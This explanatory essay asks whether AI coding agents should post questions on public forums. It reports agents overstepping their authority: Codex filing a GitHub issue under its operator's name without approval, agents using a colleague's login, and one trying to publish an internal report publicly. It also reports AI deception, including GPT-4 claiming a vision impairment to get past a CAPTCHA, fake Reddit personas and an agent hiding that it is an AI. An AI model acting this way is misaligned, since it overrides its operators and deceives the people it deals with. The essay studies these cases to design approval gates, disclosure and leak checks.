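# Should AI Agents Ask People Questions on Public Forums?

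## What it means for an AI agent to ask the public

AI agents are programs, built around a large language model, that work on a task over many steps and can run commands, use other software and post on websites. Many programmers now use them to write and fix code. An agent that gets stuck can describe the problem on a public forum and wait for someone who knows the answer, as programmers have done for decades. The people who answer are mostly unpaid, and the forums' customs developed when the people asking were human. Ordinary coding agents can already post on these forums, so whether they should, and on what terms, is a practical question.

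### An overnight run

Nikola Balić describes one case in *AI Agent Filed an Issue As Me*, an account of leaving Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to run overnight in a virtual machine (a simulated computer inside a real one). Balić has worked on marketing for several software start-ups and teaches at the University of Split. The account is undated, but its place in Balić's list of articles suggests about January 2026.

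The task concerned a fault in firmware, the low-level software that runs a device. Balić was writing the firmware for the ESP32-P4, a small processor, and testing it in Wokwi, a chip simulator. The firmware stalled in the bootloader, the program that runs first when a chip starts, at the point where it should have switched on the chip's source of randomness. A simple example program, hello_world, started normally.

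To investigate, Codex could run firmware in Wokwi from the command line and load it onto physical devices. It also had tools that used the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting agents to outside software. Through that protocol, according to Wokwi's *MCP Support* page, an agent can run simulations and automated tests and read the text a simulated chip outputs as it runs. Balić wanted the agent to try something, see the result and try again without waiting for a person. He also gave it the command-line tool for GitHub, a software development site, logged in to his own account. He wanted it to escalate problems when stuck, but he had not thought through what escalating might include.

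The agent got no further than Balić had. The logs showed no obvious cause, and local experiments didn't help. So it ran a command that created issue number 1067 in Wokwi's GitHub issue tracker, a usually public list of a software project's faults and requests. The command posted the issue without a preview or a confirmation step. The issue appeared under Balić's name, with nothing to mark it as an agent's work.

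By his account the report was good. It described the environment, gave steps to reproduce the fault, and included logs from the failing firmware and, as a control, the working example. Nobody had approved it, and Balić learned about it only when he woke up. Wokwi's maintainer, Uri Shaked, asked whether he had solved the problem. Balić admitted that he had left Codex running by itself and that it had run out of other things to try. Shaked thanked him for explaining and wrote that Wokwi was trying to learn how people use it with coding agents. Balić then closed the issue.

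Shaked's good humour is weak evidence of how a volunteer would react, because he co-founded Wokwi, according to his Smashing Magazine profile, and so has a stake in how people use it. Balić attributes the outcome to luck, because another maintainer might have treated the report as spam or banned the account. The logs and file paths in the post did no harm, but posting such details could have exposed a password.

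The agent had not malfunctioned. It had been told to solve a problem, and it had a working login and no rule against using it. Balić traces the trouble to a set-up that put every command in one category, so that posting to the internet needed no more authority than reading a local file. *My AI Contributed to Open Source Without Telling Me* (2026) describes a similar gap. A coding agent submitted a change to a software project called Gastown, the maintainers accepted it, and the agent's operator found out only because someone complimented the work. That agent contributed code rather than asking for help, but its operator was just as absent.

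### Agents, operators and public questions

The word "agent" has no settled meaning. Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, acknowledges this and defines agents as models "calling tools in a loop to achieve a goal". This loop explains much about the Codex case. The model produces a command, other software runs it and returns the result, and the model produces the next command. An agent that has run out of promising experiments may still produce another command, and if it has a posting tool, that command may be a post.

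An agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps and can act through tools, including by posting online. Its operator is the person or organisation that runs it and is responsible for what it does. In this case the operator is Balić, not OpenAI, which built Codex. A public question is a request for information that an agent posts where strangers can read and answer it, such as a forum, a question-and-answer site or an issue tracker.

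Codex wrote its post as a bug report, but was in effect asking why one program stalls where another runs. Bug reports and questions often overlap, which matters to the people who receive them. If the fault was in Wokwi's simulator, the company got some free testing, but if it was in Balić's firmware, the company was left to debug a stranger's code. Comparing the firmware with hello_world could not show where the fault was, since custom firmware may use parts of a simulator that a simple example doesn't.

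Searching old answers differs from asking a new question because reading an archive takes up nobody's attention. Stack Overflow (2025), the best-known question-and-answer site for programmers, tells students to search the site and try its AI search tool before they ask the community. An agent can do this faster and more thoroughly than a student. The search fails only when nobody has yet written down the problem, which could easily be true of a stall in one person's custom firmware.

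Asking the public also differs from asking one's own operator, who knows what the task is for, can see the private files and has at least implicitly agreed to some interruptions. Balić had already failed to explain the stall, so he could not have explained it to the agent, but he could have told it whether it was allowed to post. The agent would have had to sit idle for a few hours because he was asleep.

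An expert hired to answer a question is paid for their time, can refuse the job, and can be bound by contract to keep the details private. But volunteer sites cannot simply copy this arrangement. *Good Question!* (Wachs, Röseler and colleagues, 2026), a study of Stack Overflow, cites earlier research in which money tended to weaken people's own reasons for contributing, while symbolic recognition could strengthen them.

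Since 2026 agents can also ask one another. In June Stack Overflow (2026) opened a test version of Stack Overflow for Agents, a separate service that agents use through an API. An agent searches it first and, if the search fails, can post a question that records what it tried, what did not work and what obstacle remains. Other agents can reply, and those that later meet the same problem report whether the fix worked. Agents earn reputation more for this checking than for posting. Each agent belongs to a human account. InfoQ's *AI Coding Agents Get a Stack Overflow of Their Own* (2026) reports that publication requires review and approval, but Stack Overflow's announcement describes a looser arrangement, in which an instruction file tells the agent to show its draft to its owner. Mozilla.ai has built a similar store called cq, and its post *cq exchange* describes private areas and a public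 one where agents save what they have learned.

On services like these, a poor question mostly wastes computing time, although it can also take up human time on Stack Overflow, which invites developers to check the fixes. The weakness of these services is that agents with similar training may get stuck on similar problems. A person who designed the simulator, or who once had trouble with the same chip, may know something that no agent has come across.

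### How a question-and-answer site works

Stack Overflow, which Jeff Atwood and Joel Spolsky founded in 2008, became a model for many similar sites. A registered user posts a question with a title, a body and topic tags. Others post answers or comment to ask for details, and the asker can mark one answer as accepted. Readers vote questions and answers up or down, and a post's score is its upvotes minus its downvotes (*Understanding Suggested Edits in Stack Overflow*, 2026). Newcomers can first submit a draft question to Staging Ground, where experienced users comment on it before it goes public.

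Votes determine how prominently the site displays a post and count toward the author's reputation, a running total that publicly signals expertise and unlocks privileges such as commenting, editing and voting. An upvote on a question earns the asker 10 points, which is a lot for a beginner, since the median user in the sample that Wachs and colleagues studied had 15.

Users with enough reputation can also close a question, which stops new answers. They close questions that are too broad, invite opinion, or duplicate an earlier one, and they direct the askers of duplicates to the older page. Closing duplicates spares volunteers from writing the same answer again, but it also causes much of the site's bad feeling, since askers complain that the older answer sometimes does not fit their problem. Atwood took a milder view of duplicates in 2010, arguing that differently worded versions of one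 question help people find it through search engines.

Closing questions makes more sense given the site's purpose. Jon Skeet, one of its most prolific answerers, wrote in *Stack Overflow Culture* (2018) that the goal is "a repository of high-quality questions, and high-quality answers to those questions". He doubted that askers shared this goal, or even knew of it. Askers want a problem solved today, while the regulars want a page that will help later readers. By the regulars' standard, a tidy question can still be bad if it depends on private code that later readers won't see.

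In 2011 volunteers answered 92 per cent of questions, in a median time of 11 minutes, though the number of new questions has since fallen to a small fraction of its peak. Wachs and colleagues list several reasons people answer, drawn from earlier studies: practice, a reputation that employers can see, recognition, and the satisfaction of helping. Only a minority of askers take part again after their first exchange.

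One experiment shows how some askers start answering questions themselves. Between June and October 2022, researchers gave anonymous upvotes to randomly chosen new questions and followed 22,856 askers, most of whom served as the comparison group. Within four weeks, 18.4 per cent of the askers with an extra upvote had answered somebody else's question, against 16.3 per cent of those without. The difference persisted after twelve weeks. Much of the effect seems to occur because the upvote makes the question more visible, which attracts an answer, and the person who got help becomes more inclined to help others. The experiment ended before ChatGPT appeared, so it is evidence about people. An agent that shuts down after getting its answer contributes nothing back unless its operator arranges for it to do so.

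An issue tracker has far fewer of these mechanisms. Users earn no reputation, and there is usually no large crowd of readers to sort good posts from bad. The few people who maintain the project have to read each new issue themselves to judge whether it is worth their attention.

Programmers use the phrase "asking the Lazyweb" for asking an internet audience, on any site, for a solution that one was too lazy or too inexperienced to find. In *Lazyweb Calling*, Atwood credits the term to either the programmer known as jwz or the designer Matt Jones. Atwood argues that people who skip even basic research are "casually deciding to make your problem everyone's problem", but that those who tried and failed have done nothing wrong by asking. Once search engines index the exchange, it may also help later readers with the same problem.

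### What the question turns on

Whether an agent should post comes down to five points: need, honesty, permission, burden, and what becomes of the answers.

Atwood's test of need is whether the asker has tried to solve the problem first. Codex seems to pass, since it had logs and a control case. But the test assumes the asker is a person, who finds trying tiresome and whose giving up means something. An agent can run experiments all night with little strain on anyone's patience, so it is less clear when it has tried enough. Codex also had not yet asked the man who started it.

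Honesty concerns what readers believe about who is asking. Shaked asked Balić a follow-up question, naturally believing that Balić had written the report. Someone who thinks they are answering a person may explain more, or ask for another test, because they assume the person will learn from the explanation and run the test.

An agent needs permission from both its operator and the people who run the forum or tracker. For operators, Espressif, which makes the ESP32 chips, advises developers who use coding agents to require explicit approval for sensitive or destructive actions, and Balić now wants people to publish what agents draft. Some of the people who run forums and trackers may want more from agents. 0hmx (2026) complained in July on the community forum of the circuit-design project tscircuit that agents had no easy way to report bugs and missing features. 0hmx proposed an interface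 where a stuck agent could submit its files and describe where it got stuck. The interface would then open a GitHub issue for the project's contributors to investigate.

Burden is the time a question takes from people who never agreed to work for the operator. One well-made issue takes little time, but Balić worries that agents could send small projects more reports than their maintainers can sort.

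Finally, the answers can outlast the task. They may help later readers and train later models. Wachs and colleagues note that Stack Overflow's network of sites supplies about 3.4 times as much text as Wikipedia to The Pile, a widely used collection of training data. But a thread can also leave little of use. Balić mentions the explanation he owed Shaked and the closing of the issue, but no fix for the stalled bootloader, so the next person whose firmware stops at that line may find a careful description of the problem without a solution.

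## Deciding whether to post a question

### What an answer is worth

An answer is useful only if it could change what the asker does next. Decision theorists call the expected improvement from having the answer the value of information. In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) trace the idea to Raiffa and Schlaifer (1961) and turn it into a procedure for an agent that is unsure what its user wants.

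The agent lists the things the user might want and gives each a probability. It works out the value of the best action it could take now. For each question it might ask, it simulates the likely answers, updates the probabilities after each, and averages the value of the best action that would follow. The question is worth that average minus the value of acting now. The agent subtracts a fixed penalty per question and asks the question with the highest positive result. If no result is positive, it acts. Dong and colleagues tested this method on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight choice and online shopping. It matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 combinations of task and penalty. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) uses much the same comparison.

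The cost in this rule is the user's own time and effort, and the user is also the person who wants the task done. With a public question, much of the cost falls on strangers who gain nothing when the task succeeds, while some of the benefit may go to later readers. A rule for public questions needs terms for both. The agent should post only if

(p₁ − p₀) × V + B > C + E + R

Here p₀ is the chance that the agent completes the task without posting, p₁ is the chance if it posts, and V is what success is worth to the operator. B is the benefit to later readers who find the question and its answer. C is the burden on the agent's side, including computing, delay and the time the operator spends checking the post. E is the time and trouble the question causes everyone else. R is the privacy risk, which is the chance that the post reveals something damaging multiplied by the damage.

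It is easy to set p₀ too low. It should reflect the agent's next-best option, which is seldom to give up. Codex, for instance, could have waited until Balić woke up. The estimate of p₁ has to allow for silence, wrong answers and answers that the agent cannot use. *From Questions to Decisions* (2026), a benchmark for agents that question people, describes a good agent as one that finds the few facts that would change its decision. That test is useful here because if an agent would rewrite the faulty module whatever the forum replied, p₁ equals p₀ and the answer does not help with the task.

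### An example with invented numbers

Suppose an agent is stuck on a fault in private firmware. It has a 40 per cent chance of fixing the fault alone and a 55 per cent chance with a forum's help. A fix is worth $200 to the operator, so the extra 15 percentage points are worth $30. Generating and checking a draft question costs $5. There is a 1 per cent chance that the logs expose a password, which would cost $500 to put right, so the expected cost of the privacy risk is also $5.

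In this invented example, sixty people each spend half a minute on the post, and two volunteers each spend half an hour trying to reproduce the fault. At 50 cents a minute, those 90 minutes cost $45. Few later readers will have the same private code, so the benefit to them is only $5.

| | Operator alone | Everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Better chance of success | +$30 | +$30 |
| Benefit to later readers | – | +$5 |
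| Agent's own cost | −$5 | −$5 |
| External cost | – | −$45 |
| Privacy risk | −$5 | −$5 |
| Total | +$20 | −$20 |

An operator who considers only the first column will post in this case and every similar one, even though each post leaves people as a whole $20 worse off.

Small changes can reverse the result. If the agent supplied a short program that showed the fault, and each volunteer needed five minutes instead of thirty, the external cost would fall to $20 and the total would rise to $5, minus the cost of writing the program. If the fault were in a widely used simulator, and the thread saved 40 later users ten minutes each, the benefit to readers would be $200 and the post would be well worth making. However, an agent can estimate its own costs far better than it can estimate the external cost or the benefit to readers.

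### Cheaper steps first

Several other steps might solve the problem with little or no burden on strangers. Each step that could work raises p₀, which reduces what a post would add.

An agent should check the documentation first. This won't help if the behaviour is undocumented, as when a simulator leaves out part of a chip and its manual does not mention the omission. Existing answers may then explain the behaviour, unless the problem is new or the answers describe an old version.

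How long should an agent keep searching? Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, model an agent that can either search existing records or ask a busy person. Let p be the probability that the answer is in the records, and α the chance that one search finds it if it is there. After k failed searches, the chance that the next one succeeds is

q(k) = pα(1 − α)ᵏ / (1 − p + p(1 − α)ᵏ)

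Each failed search makes it more likely that the answer isn't there. In one of their examples, p is 0.6 and α is 0.5, so the first search has a 30 per cent chance of success. After one failure the chance is 21 per cent, and after four it is 4 per cent. How soon asking becomes the better choice depends heavily on the cost of interrupting someone. If one period of delay costs 1 unit, the agent in this example should ask at once when an interruption costs 1.5 units or less, after three failed searches when it costs 8, and after six when it costs 60.

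A forum post interrupts many people at once, so it falls towards the high end of that range. An agent should therefore search for much longer before posting than before asking its operator. The model's exact thresholds don't apply to forum posts, because the model assumes that the agent knows p and α and that every answer is correct.

If searching fails, the agent can try to reproduce the fault in the smallest program that still shows it. Removing code piece by piece often reveals the cause, and if it doesn't, the agent can include the small program in its question for volunteers to run. This doesn't work when the fault is intermittent or depends on hardware or data the agent can't copy, and it doesn't apply to questions that aren't about faults.

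Only the operator knows some facts, such as a project's budget or the reason for an odd design choice, so a forum could not supply them. In *From Questions to Decisions*, some of the facts that matter to a decision are missing from both the request and the records, and only the person who set the task has them. Asking the operator doesn't help when the operator doesn't know the answer, as in Balić's case, or can't be reached in time.

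An agent may still be able to get help from an operator who is away. Wang and colleagues show that an agent with other work to do can be better off asking sooner, because the answer may arrive while it works. It can also keep searching and withdraw the question if it finds the answer. Withdrawing a public question saves less of other people's time, since some may already have read it or started answering.

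The last step before posting is to pay an expert. This doesn't work when the fee exceeds the value of the task or when nobody sells the knowledge. For example, walkers who live nearby may know whether a footpath floods in March, and people who have had an operation know what the first weeks at home are like. The need for such local knowledge or lived experience is among the strongest reasons to ask the public.

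This order ranks the steps by the burden they place on everyone. An operator who considered only their own burden would put the forum before the expert, because volunteers answer for free.

### Permission to speak for someone

Even when the considerations favour posting, the agent still needs permission. Balić distinguishes capability from authority, since a login lets an agent post but does not entitle it to speak for the account's owner. A post under someone's name commits that person to answer the replies and becomes part of their public record. The operator in *My AI Contributed to Open Source Without Telling Me* noticed that his GitHub profile would have credited him with work in the programming language Go that he never did.

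An agent may even post under the name of someone other than its operator. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) continued real coding sessions with another model playing the user. In one scenario, the user asked the agent to submit some code. The agent's own login failed, but a nearby file contained a named colleague's working login. In 1% to 6% of sessions, depending on the model, the agent used the colleague's account, so the work appeared to be hers. The true tendency may be higher, because in some sessions the agent never found her login. In one session, the simulated user objected, and the agent used the colleague's account again to close the submission.

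Clear instructions help keep agents within what the user has authorised. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents harmless jobs, such as tidying a folder, and recorded actions that went beyond that authorisation. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, overstepped in none of the runs when the prompt stated what it was allowed to do, but in 17.1 per cent when the researchers removed only that statement from the same tasks.

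The software around the model had an even larger effect. A system that stops to ask before continuing had rates of 0.2 to 4.5 per cent, depending on the model, against 5.4 to 27.7 per cent for more permissive systems. The scenarios centred on files, settings and credentials rather than forum posts, so the rates are weak evidence of how often agents would post without permission. But the Codex incident, in which nobody had set such limits, is consistent with the higher rates in permissive systems.

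### The approval gate

An approval gate lets an agent draft a post but requires a person to approve it before it is published. Balić's version blocks all outside posts by default. When the agent tries to post, the software intercepts the command and saves a draft, along with the time, the agent's version and an identifier for the run. The operator can then edit, publish or discard the draft.

Existing tools can separate reading from posting. OpenAI (2026) describes how it runs Codex on its staff's computers. One rule lets the agent view and list proposed code changes on GitHub without approval, but does not cover creating them. The agent needs approval to access unfamiliar websites, and the settings block Pastebin, a site for sharing text publicly.

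Balić also suggests giving agents their own accounts, with separate, narrower access rights. Readers could then tell the agent's posts from the operator's. He doubts this would work for someone with thousands of agents. A separate account also does not by itself give the agent permission to use it. A person may have to open the account, since Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* bars its browser agent from creating accounts. The same guide advises users to watch closely when the agent sends messages in their name.

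The main objection to approval gates is that they slow agents down and people stop reading what they approve. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) report in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that frustrated users switch off the restrictions, write rules that allow almost anything, or approve commands they don't understand.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 per cent of the agent's permission requests. Most requests are probably safe, so Anthropic also tested whether people would refuse a dangerous one. It hired 1,053 testers and showed each of them one plainly dangerous command during a coding session. Only 13.6 per cent refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent when the command appeared early in a session and about 5 per cent when it appeared after 50 or more requests. An automated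 reviewer blocked 89 per cent of the same commands.

Both companies therefore hand most approvals to a second AI system. According to Trębacz and colleagues, OpenAI's version stops for a person about 200 times less often than manual approval does.

These findings are a good reason not to ask people to approve every command, but they are weaker evidence against asking them to approve posts. An overnight run may produce hundreds of commands and only one draft, which the operator can read in a minute. People also seem to pay more attention when they have something substantial to judge. Anthropic found that users reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude Code proposes, against 3 per cent of single permission requests. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer who uses automated approval for all his own coding but switches to manual review for work that touches other teams,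 such as comments on their code.

None of this evidence measures how carefully people read drafts of public posts. Users may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, not because they spotted a danger. Still, an automated reviewer would be a poor replacement for the operator here. OpenAI designed its reviewer to stop serious harm to the user or the user's organisation, and a polite post that wastes an hour of a stranger's time doesn't harm either of them.

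Automated review works better as an extra check. When one of Anthropic's own agents could not upload an internal report to a company drive, it tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site. An automated reviewer blocked the attempt and asked the user what to do.

Waiting for approval takes time, and the agent may have to wait overnight if the operator is asleep. That delay is usually tolerable for a task that can wait several hours for a forum's reply.

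### How a good question leaks

Volunteers can't diagnose a fault without details, but those details can expose confidential information. *Secret Leak Detection in Software Issue Reports using LLMs* (2024) lists what people paste when they describe a bug: logs, error messages, shell commands and records of what a program was doing when it failed. Any of these may contain a password or an access key. File paths can reveal a user's name, a client or an unannounced product.

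People are bad at catching such leaks, even when looking for them. In *IssueGuard*, Rahman, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) asked 50 people to submit bug reports on GitHub and told them to check for passwords and keys, but 66 per cent still submitted some they had overlooked. The researchers built a scanner that checks a report before it is posted, including from the command line, as Codex's was. On 178 real projects it found 87 per cent of the secrets, but about half its warnings were false alarms. An approval gate is therefore safer with a scanner in front of it, though a person still has to judge the warnings. The scanner also looks only for secrets like passwords and keys, so it would miss a description of an unreleased product.

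Unreleased work can leak gradually, through questions that look harmless individually. In *MosaicLeaks* (Gurung, Gella and colleagues, 2026), agents answered questions that required both private company documents and web searches. A second model was given only the searches and tried to infer private facts. In one illustration, three ordinary-looking searches together revealed that a retailer's online traffic had grown by 15 per cent in 2020.

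One small model leaked private information in 34.0 per cent of tasks. Training it only to succeed at the tasks raised the figure to 51.8 per cent, partly because the model searched more. Training that also penalised leaks cut the figure to 6.5 per cent, with almost the same success rate. This last model still searched more often than the original, but it named the company in 16.8 per cent of its searches instead of 42.9 per cent. Telling models to be careful had uneven effects.

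The observer in this experiment saw every search in order, which Gurung and colleagues treat as close to a worst case. On a public forum, this level of access is normal because anyone can read all the questions an account has posted. Searching the web takes less effort than posting, but the results mean that it also carries some privacy risk.

Agents may also look for information they were not meant to use. *GapLeak* (2026) examines cases where a website requests information that is missing from an agent's authorised sources but available from another source it can reach. The agent may use that other source rather than leave the field empty. A bug-report form that requires a configuration file could lead an agent to do the same.

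Personal questions raise similar problems. *AgentDAM* (Zharmagambetov, 2025) tested whether agents practise data minimisation, which means using sensitive information only when a task needs it, and found that they often used more. *SPILLage* (Roh, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) found the same on Amazon and eBay. An agent shopping for glucose test strips, for example, needs to know that its user has diabetes but has no reason to reveal the user's divorce or income. Agents disclosed details of this kind even though no one was trying to extract them. Removing the irrelevant details beforehand raised task success by up to 17.9 per cent.

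Roh and colleagues judge such disclosures by contextual integrity, the idea that information should flow only in ways that suit the setting where someone shared it. For example, a patient who discusses a diagnosis with a doctor doesn't expect to find it on a forum. If the question concerns a legal dispute, the other side may read it.

Removing irrelevant details helps less here, because the question is often about the diagnosis or dispute itself. The diagnosis or dispute may also involve someone other than the operator, such as a parent or a client. That person may not know that an agent is involved, and the operator's approval of the post does not replace that person's consent.

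## What the agent should disclose

An operator who approves a post still has to decide what the post should tell readers about its origin. Disclosure means telling them that the asker is an AI, who runs it, and what the answers are for. The issue Codex filed about Balić's firmware described the fault thoroughly but included none of this.

### Five facts a volunteer might want

A volunteer deciding whether to help might want to know that the asker is an AI, who runs it, why it is asking, what it has tried, and whether the answers will train a model. These facts affect different decisions, so disclosing one doesn't make up for withholding another.

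Knowing that the asker is an AI changes what sort of reply is worth writing. A patient explanation does little lasting good if the agent shuts down after its task. But a volunteer can ask an agent to run twenty variations of a test without feeling rude, and has reason to check the results, because language models sometimes describe tests they never ran. Readers may also doubt that an agent's thanks express anyone's gratitude. *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication* (2025) found that people treat messages labelled as AI-assisted as weaker evidence of the sender's moral character.

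"AI" can also mean anything from a corrected sentence to a post that no person has read. *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop* (2026), a study of software projects' rules for contributors, reports that one project, picoclaw, requires contributors to state whether their code is fully AI-generated, mostly AI-generated or mostly human-written. For a question, it matters most whether a person understands the problem and can discuss it. Someone who used a model to tidy their English does and can, but the operator of an agent running overnight may not know that there is a problem.

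Volunteers who know who operates an agent know who will answer follow-up questions and whom to complain to. This may also affect whether they help for free, since some people would do so for a student but expect a large company to pay. There is more reason to ask for this information from agents than from human askers, who often use pseudonyms, because one operator can run many agents under many names, and a volunteer who blocks one may meet another the next day. A legal name isn't always necessary, and it could reveal what a company is working on. A lasting pseudonym that links all of an operator's agents, with a way to reach the person behind it, would serve most of the same purposes.

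The reason for asking can change what volunteers answer and whether they answer at all. A volunteer who learns that some firmware only needs to run in a simulator might suggest skipping a faulty step, which would be bad advice for a product on sale. Others may not want to help with a weapon or a rival's product, and some would feel cheated to learn that the problem was invented to test the agent.

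The agent should say what it has already tried so that volunteers don't suggest it again. Readers can check this part of the disclosure if the post includes logs and a program that reproduces the fault.

The agent should disclose whether replies will be used to train a model, because someone who is glad to help one stranger may object to improving a commercial model for free. An operator can say what it will do with the replies, but it can't promise that nobody else will collect them from a public page.

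For the stalled firmware, all five facts would fit in a short paragraph:

> An AI coding agent wrote this question. The owner of this account runs the agent, approved the post and will read the replies. We need the firmware to start in the simulator so that we can test it without a device. The agent compared the failing log with the one from hello_world, and both are attached. We won't train a model on the answers, but other people may copy this page.

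### A sound question with a false story

A question can mislead readers about the asker even when its technical details are accurate. Suppose an agent wants to know how soon people can climb stairs after a knee operation, and invents a mother who is coming home on Friday. A reader who once nursed a parent may spend an evening writing a reply because they believe the asker is in the same position. Another may leave out the complications to avoid alarming a worried son or daughter, which makes the answer less useful to the agent's operator. If a third asks how old the mother is, the agent has to admit that it lied or lie again.

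An early example comes from OpenAI's system card for GPT-4 (2023), a report on the model's risks. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, was testing what the model could do with money and some human help. The model needed to get past a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to block bots, so it messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do small jobs. The worker asked, half joking, whether he was talking to a robot. The model wrote in its reasoning that it should not reveal that it was a robot and should make up an excuse. It told the worker that it had a vision impairment, and he solved the puzzle.

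This was a single staged exchange between a paid worker and a model that is now several generations old, so it is weak evidence of how often current agents lie. But the model overcame the worker's doubt by falsely claiming a disability, which many people would be embarrassed to question.

Researchers at the University of Zurich used invented identities on a much larger scale. Their experiment ran from November 2024 to March 2025 on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Willison writes in *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments* that the team posted AI-written replies from dozens of accounts to measure whether they could change people's minds. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* reports more than a thousand comments. The invented identities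 included a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter.

The researchers told the moderators that they had checked every comment for harm before posting it, but comments that used false identities still passed this approval gate. They also admitted breaking the forum's rule against AI-generated comments, but argued that the subject was important and that disclosure would have made the study unfeasible. An agent that wants help with firmware can't use that excuse, because its question works just as well with an AI label.

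The moderators told the forum's members about the experiment in April 2025, and the response was fierce. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) quotes Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, who called it one of the worst violations of research ethics she had seen. Sarah Gilbert of Cornell University asked whether members would still trust that they were talking to people. The university's ethics commission formally warned the lead researcher, but the university at first defended publication, saying the risks were minimal and the insights important. Reddit's chief lawyer then said the company was considering legal action. By the time 404 Media published *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, the university was saying that the results would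 not be published.

Testimony such as "I survived this" or "my mother could manage the stairs after ten days" is evidence only if it really happened to someone. A few readers who commented on Retraction Watch's article took the researchers' side, and one argued that words have the same effect whoever wrote them and that everyone on Reddit uses a pseudonym anyway. This is a fair defence of an argument, whose logic doesn't depend on its author, but not of testimony.

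The Zurich accounts replied to people rather than asking them for help, so the case is indirect evidence about agents that ask questions. An invented story in a question may do more direct harm, because volunteers put work into helping a person who doesn't exist.

### Disclosure that most readers never see

An agent can also tell one person that it is an AI without telling anyone else. An agent called Kai Gritun opened a GitHub account on 1 February 2026. Apostol reports in *AI Agent Targets OSS Maintainers with Autonomous Pull Requests, Bypassing Human Detection* that within two weeks it had submitted 103 pull requests, or proposed changes to a project's code, to 95 projects. Maintainers of widely used tools, including Nx and ESLint Plugin Unicorn, accepted some of them without knowing that the contributor was an AI. Neither its GitHub profile nor its commercial website disclosed this.

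The agent then emailed Nolan Lawson, who maintains the database PouchDB and works for the security company Socket. CSO Online's *Open source maintainers being targeted by AI agent* (2026) quotes the message, which introduced the sender as "an autonomous AI agent" and cited its accepted code as a credential. The email passed the usual checks that a message comes from the mail service it names, but they don't identify the person running an agent.

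According to Apostol, the code met the maintainers' standards. Socket worried about how quickly the agent had built its reputation, since an attacker could use the same method to gain a project's trust and then slip in something harmful. The maintainers who accepted the code had no chance to consider this risk, because the disclosure went to Lawson, not to them.

People may find a public question at any point, often through a search engine and years later, so most of them won't see a label on the agent's profile or an honest reply to someone who asked. The agent should therefore say at the top of the post that it is an AI. *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop* reports a similar rule for Terraform, a widely used infrastructure tool, where agents submitting pull requests should identify themselves in the title.

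Contributors seldom volunteer that they used AI. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (2026) examined submissions that maintainers had dismissed as "AI slop", or careless AI-generated work. Contributors disclosed the use of AI at the start in only 13.9 per cent of these submissions, and after a maintainer asked in another 1.6 per cent. The sample leaves out AI-assisted work that maintainers liked or did not recognise as such, so the disclosure rate among all AI-assisted contributions could be quite different.

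Telephone calls show that early disclosure is practical. In 2018 Google demonstrated Duplex, a system that booked a haircut by phone in a voice with humanlike hesitations. After critics objected that the salon did not know it was talking to a machine, Google said the system would identify itself. In 2025 Google began offering to call local businesses to ask about prices and availability for people using its search engine. Each call opens with a one-sentence announcement that it is automated and that Google is calling on a user's behalf.

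The reliability of a disclosure depends on the system that makes it. *AB 410*, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of a proposed disclosure law, describes a test of a phone agent from Bland AI. The agent had instructions to disclose that it was an AI, but a tester easily persuaded it to pose as a human in a mock call from a dermatology office. Persuasion would be less likely to prevent disclosure if software automatically added the label to every post.

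### Whether a label puts helpers off

If people are less willing to help an AI than a person, an operator has a motive to leave off the label that identifies its agent as an AI, and training that rewards the agent for getting answers could encourage it to pose as human.

Experiments with economic games give some support to this concern. *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (2025) describes work by Dvorak and colleagues (2024), who had people play two-player games that measure trust, fairness, cooperation and coordination. When players learned that the other player was GPT, they became less considerate in all of the games.

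*When Trust Collides* (2025) isolated the effect of labelling a partner as human or machine. Participants played the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if they cooperate. Their partners were all AI agents, but the researchers described them as a human, a large language model or a program following fixed rules. People cooperated significantly more with the supposed human, although most of the difference came from the men. Men made unsolicited cooperative moves 43.19 per cent of the time with the supposed human and 37.36 per cent with the supposed rule-based program.

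That is a relative fall of about 13 per cent. In the earlier invented example, the forum's help was worth $30 to the operator. If a label reduced that by the same proportion, the help would be worth about $26, so most of the benefit of asking would remain. This is only a rough guide, because the figure comes from players of one sex in a game against what was supposed to be a simple program.

Other results suggest that a label may matter less. *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* (2026) found that when people receive only anonymous feedback on their group as a whole, the group's behaviour, not the labels on their partners, predicts their cooperation. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) randomly assigned 2,610 people to see a flattering chatbot with no label or with one of three warnings. A plain statement that it was an AI made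 no detectable difference to how they judged it. Labels that warned about flattery lowered their trust slightly. People judging a chatbot probably already know that it is an AI, so they learn nothing new from a plain label, whereas people on a forum might be surprised by one.

*Exploring the Effects of Chatbot Anthropomorphism and Human Empathy* (2025) reviews studies in which people helped computers, robots and virtual agents. Some of the helpers benefited too, such as people who improved their own vocabulary by correcting a robot's English. A volunteer who enjoys unusual bugs may not much care whether a person or an agent ran into one.

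None of these experiments measured whether forum volunteers answer a labelled question. Researchers could test this directly by posting useful questions with and without a label, then comparing the number and quality of the answers. But posting the unlabelled questions would deceive volunteers, much as the Zurich team did, so the researchers would need the forum's agreement first. They could avoid the deception by labelling every question and varying only the other details, such as the operator's identity or the purpose.

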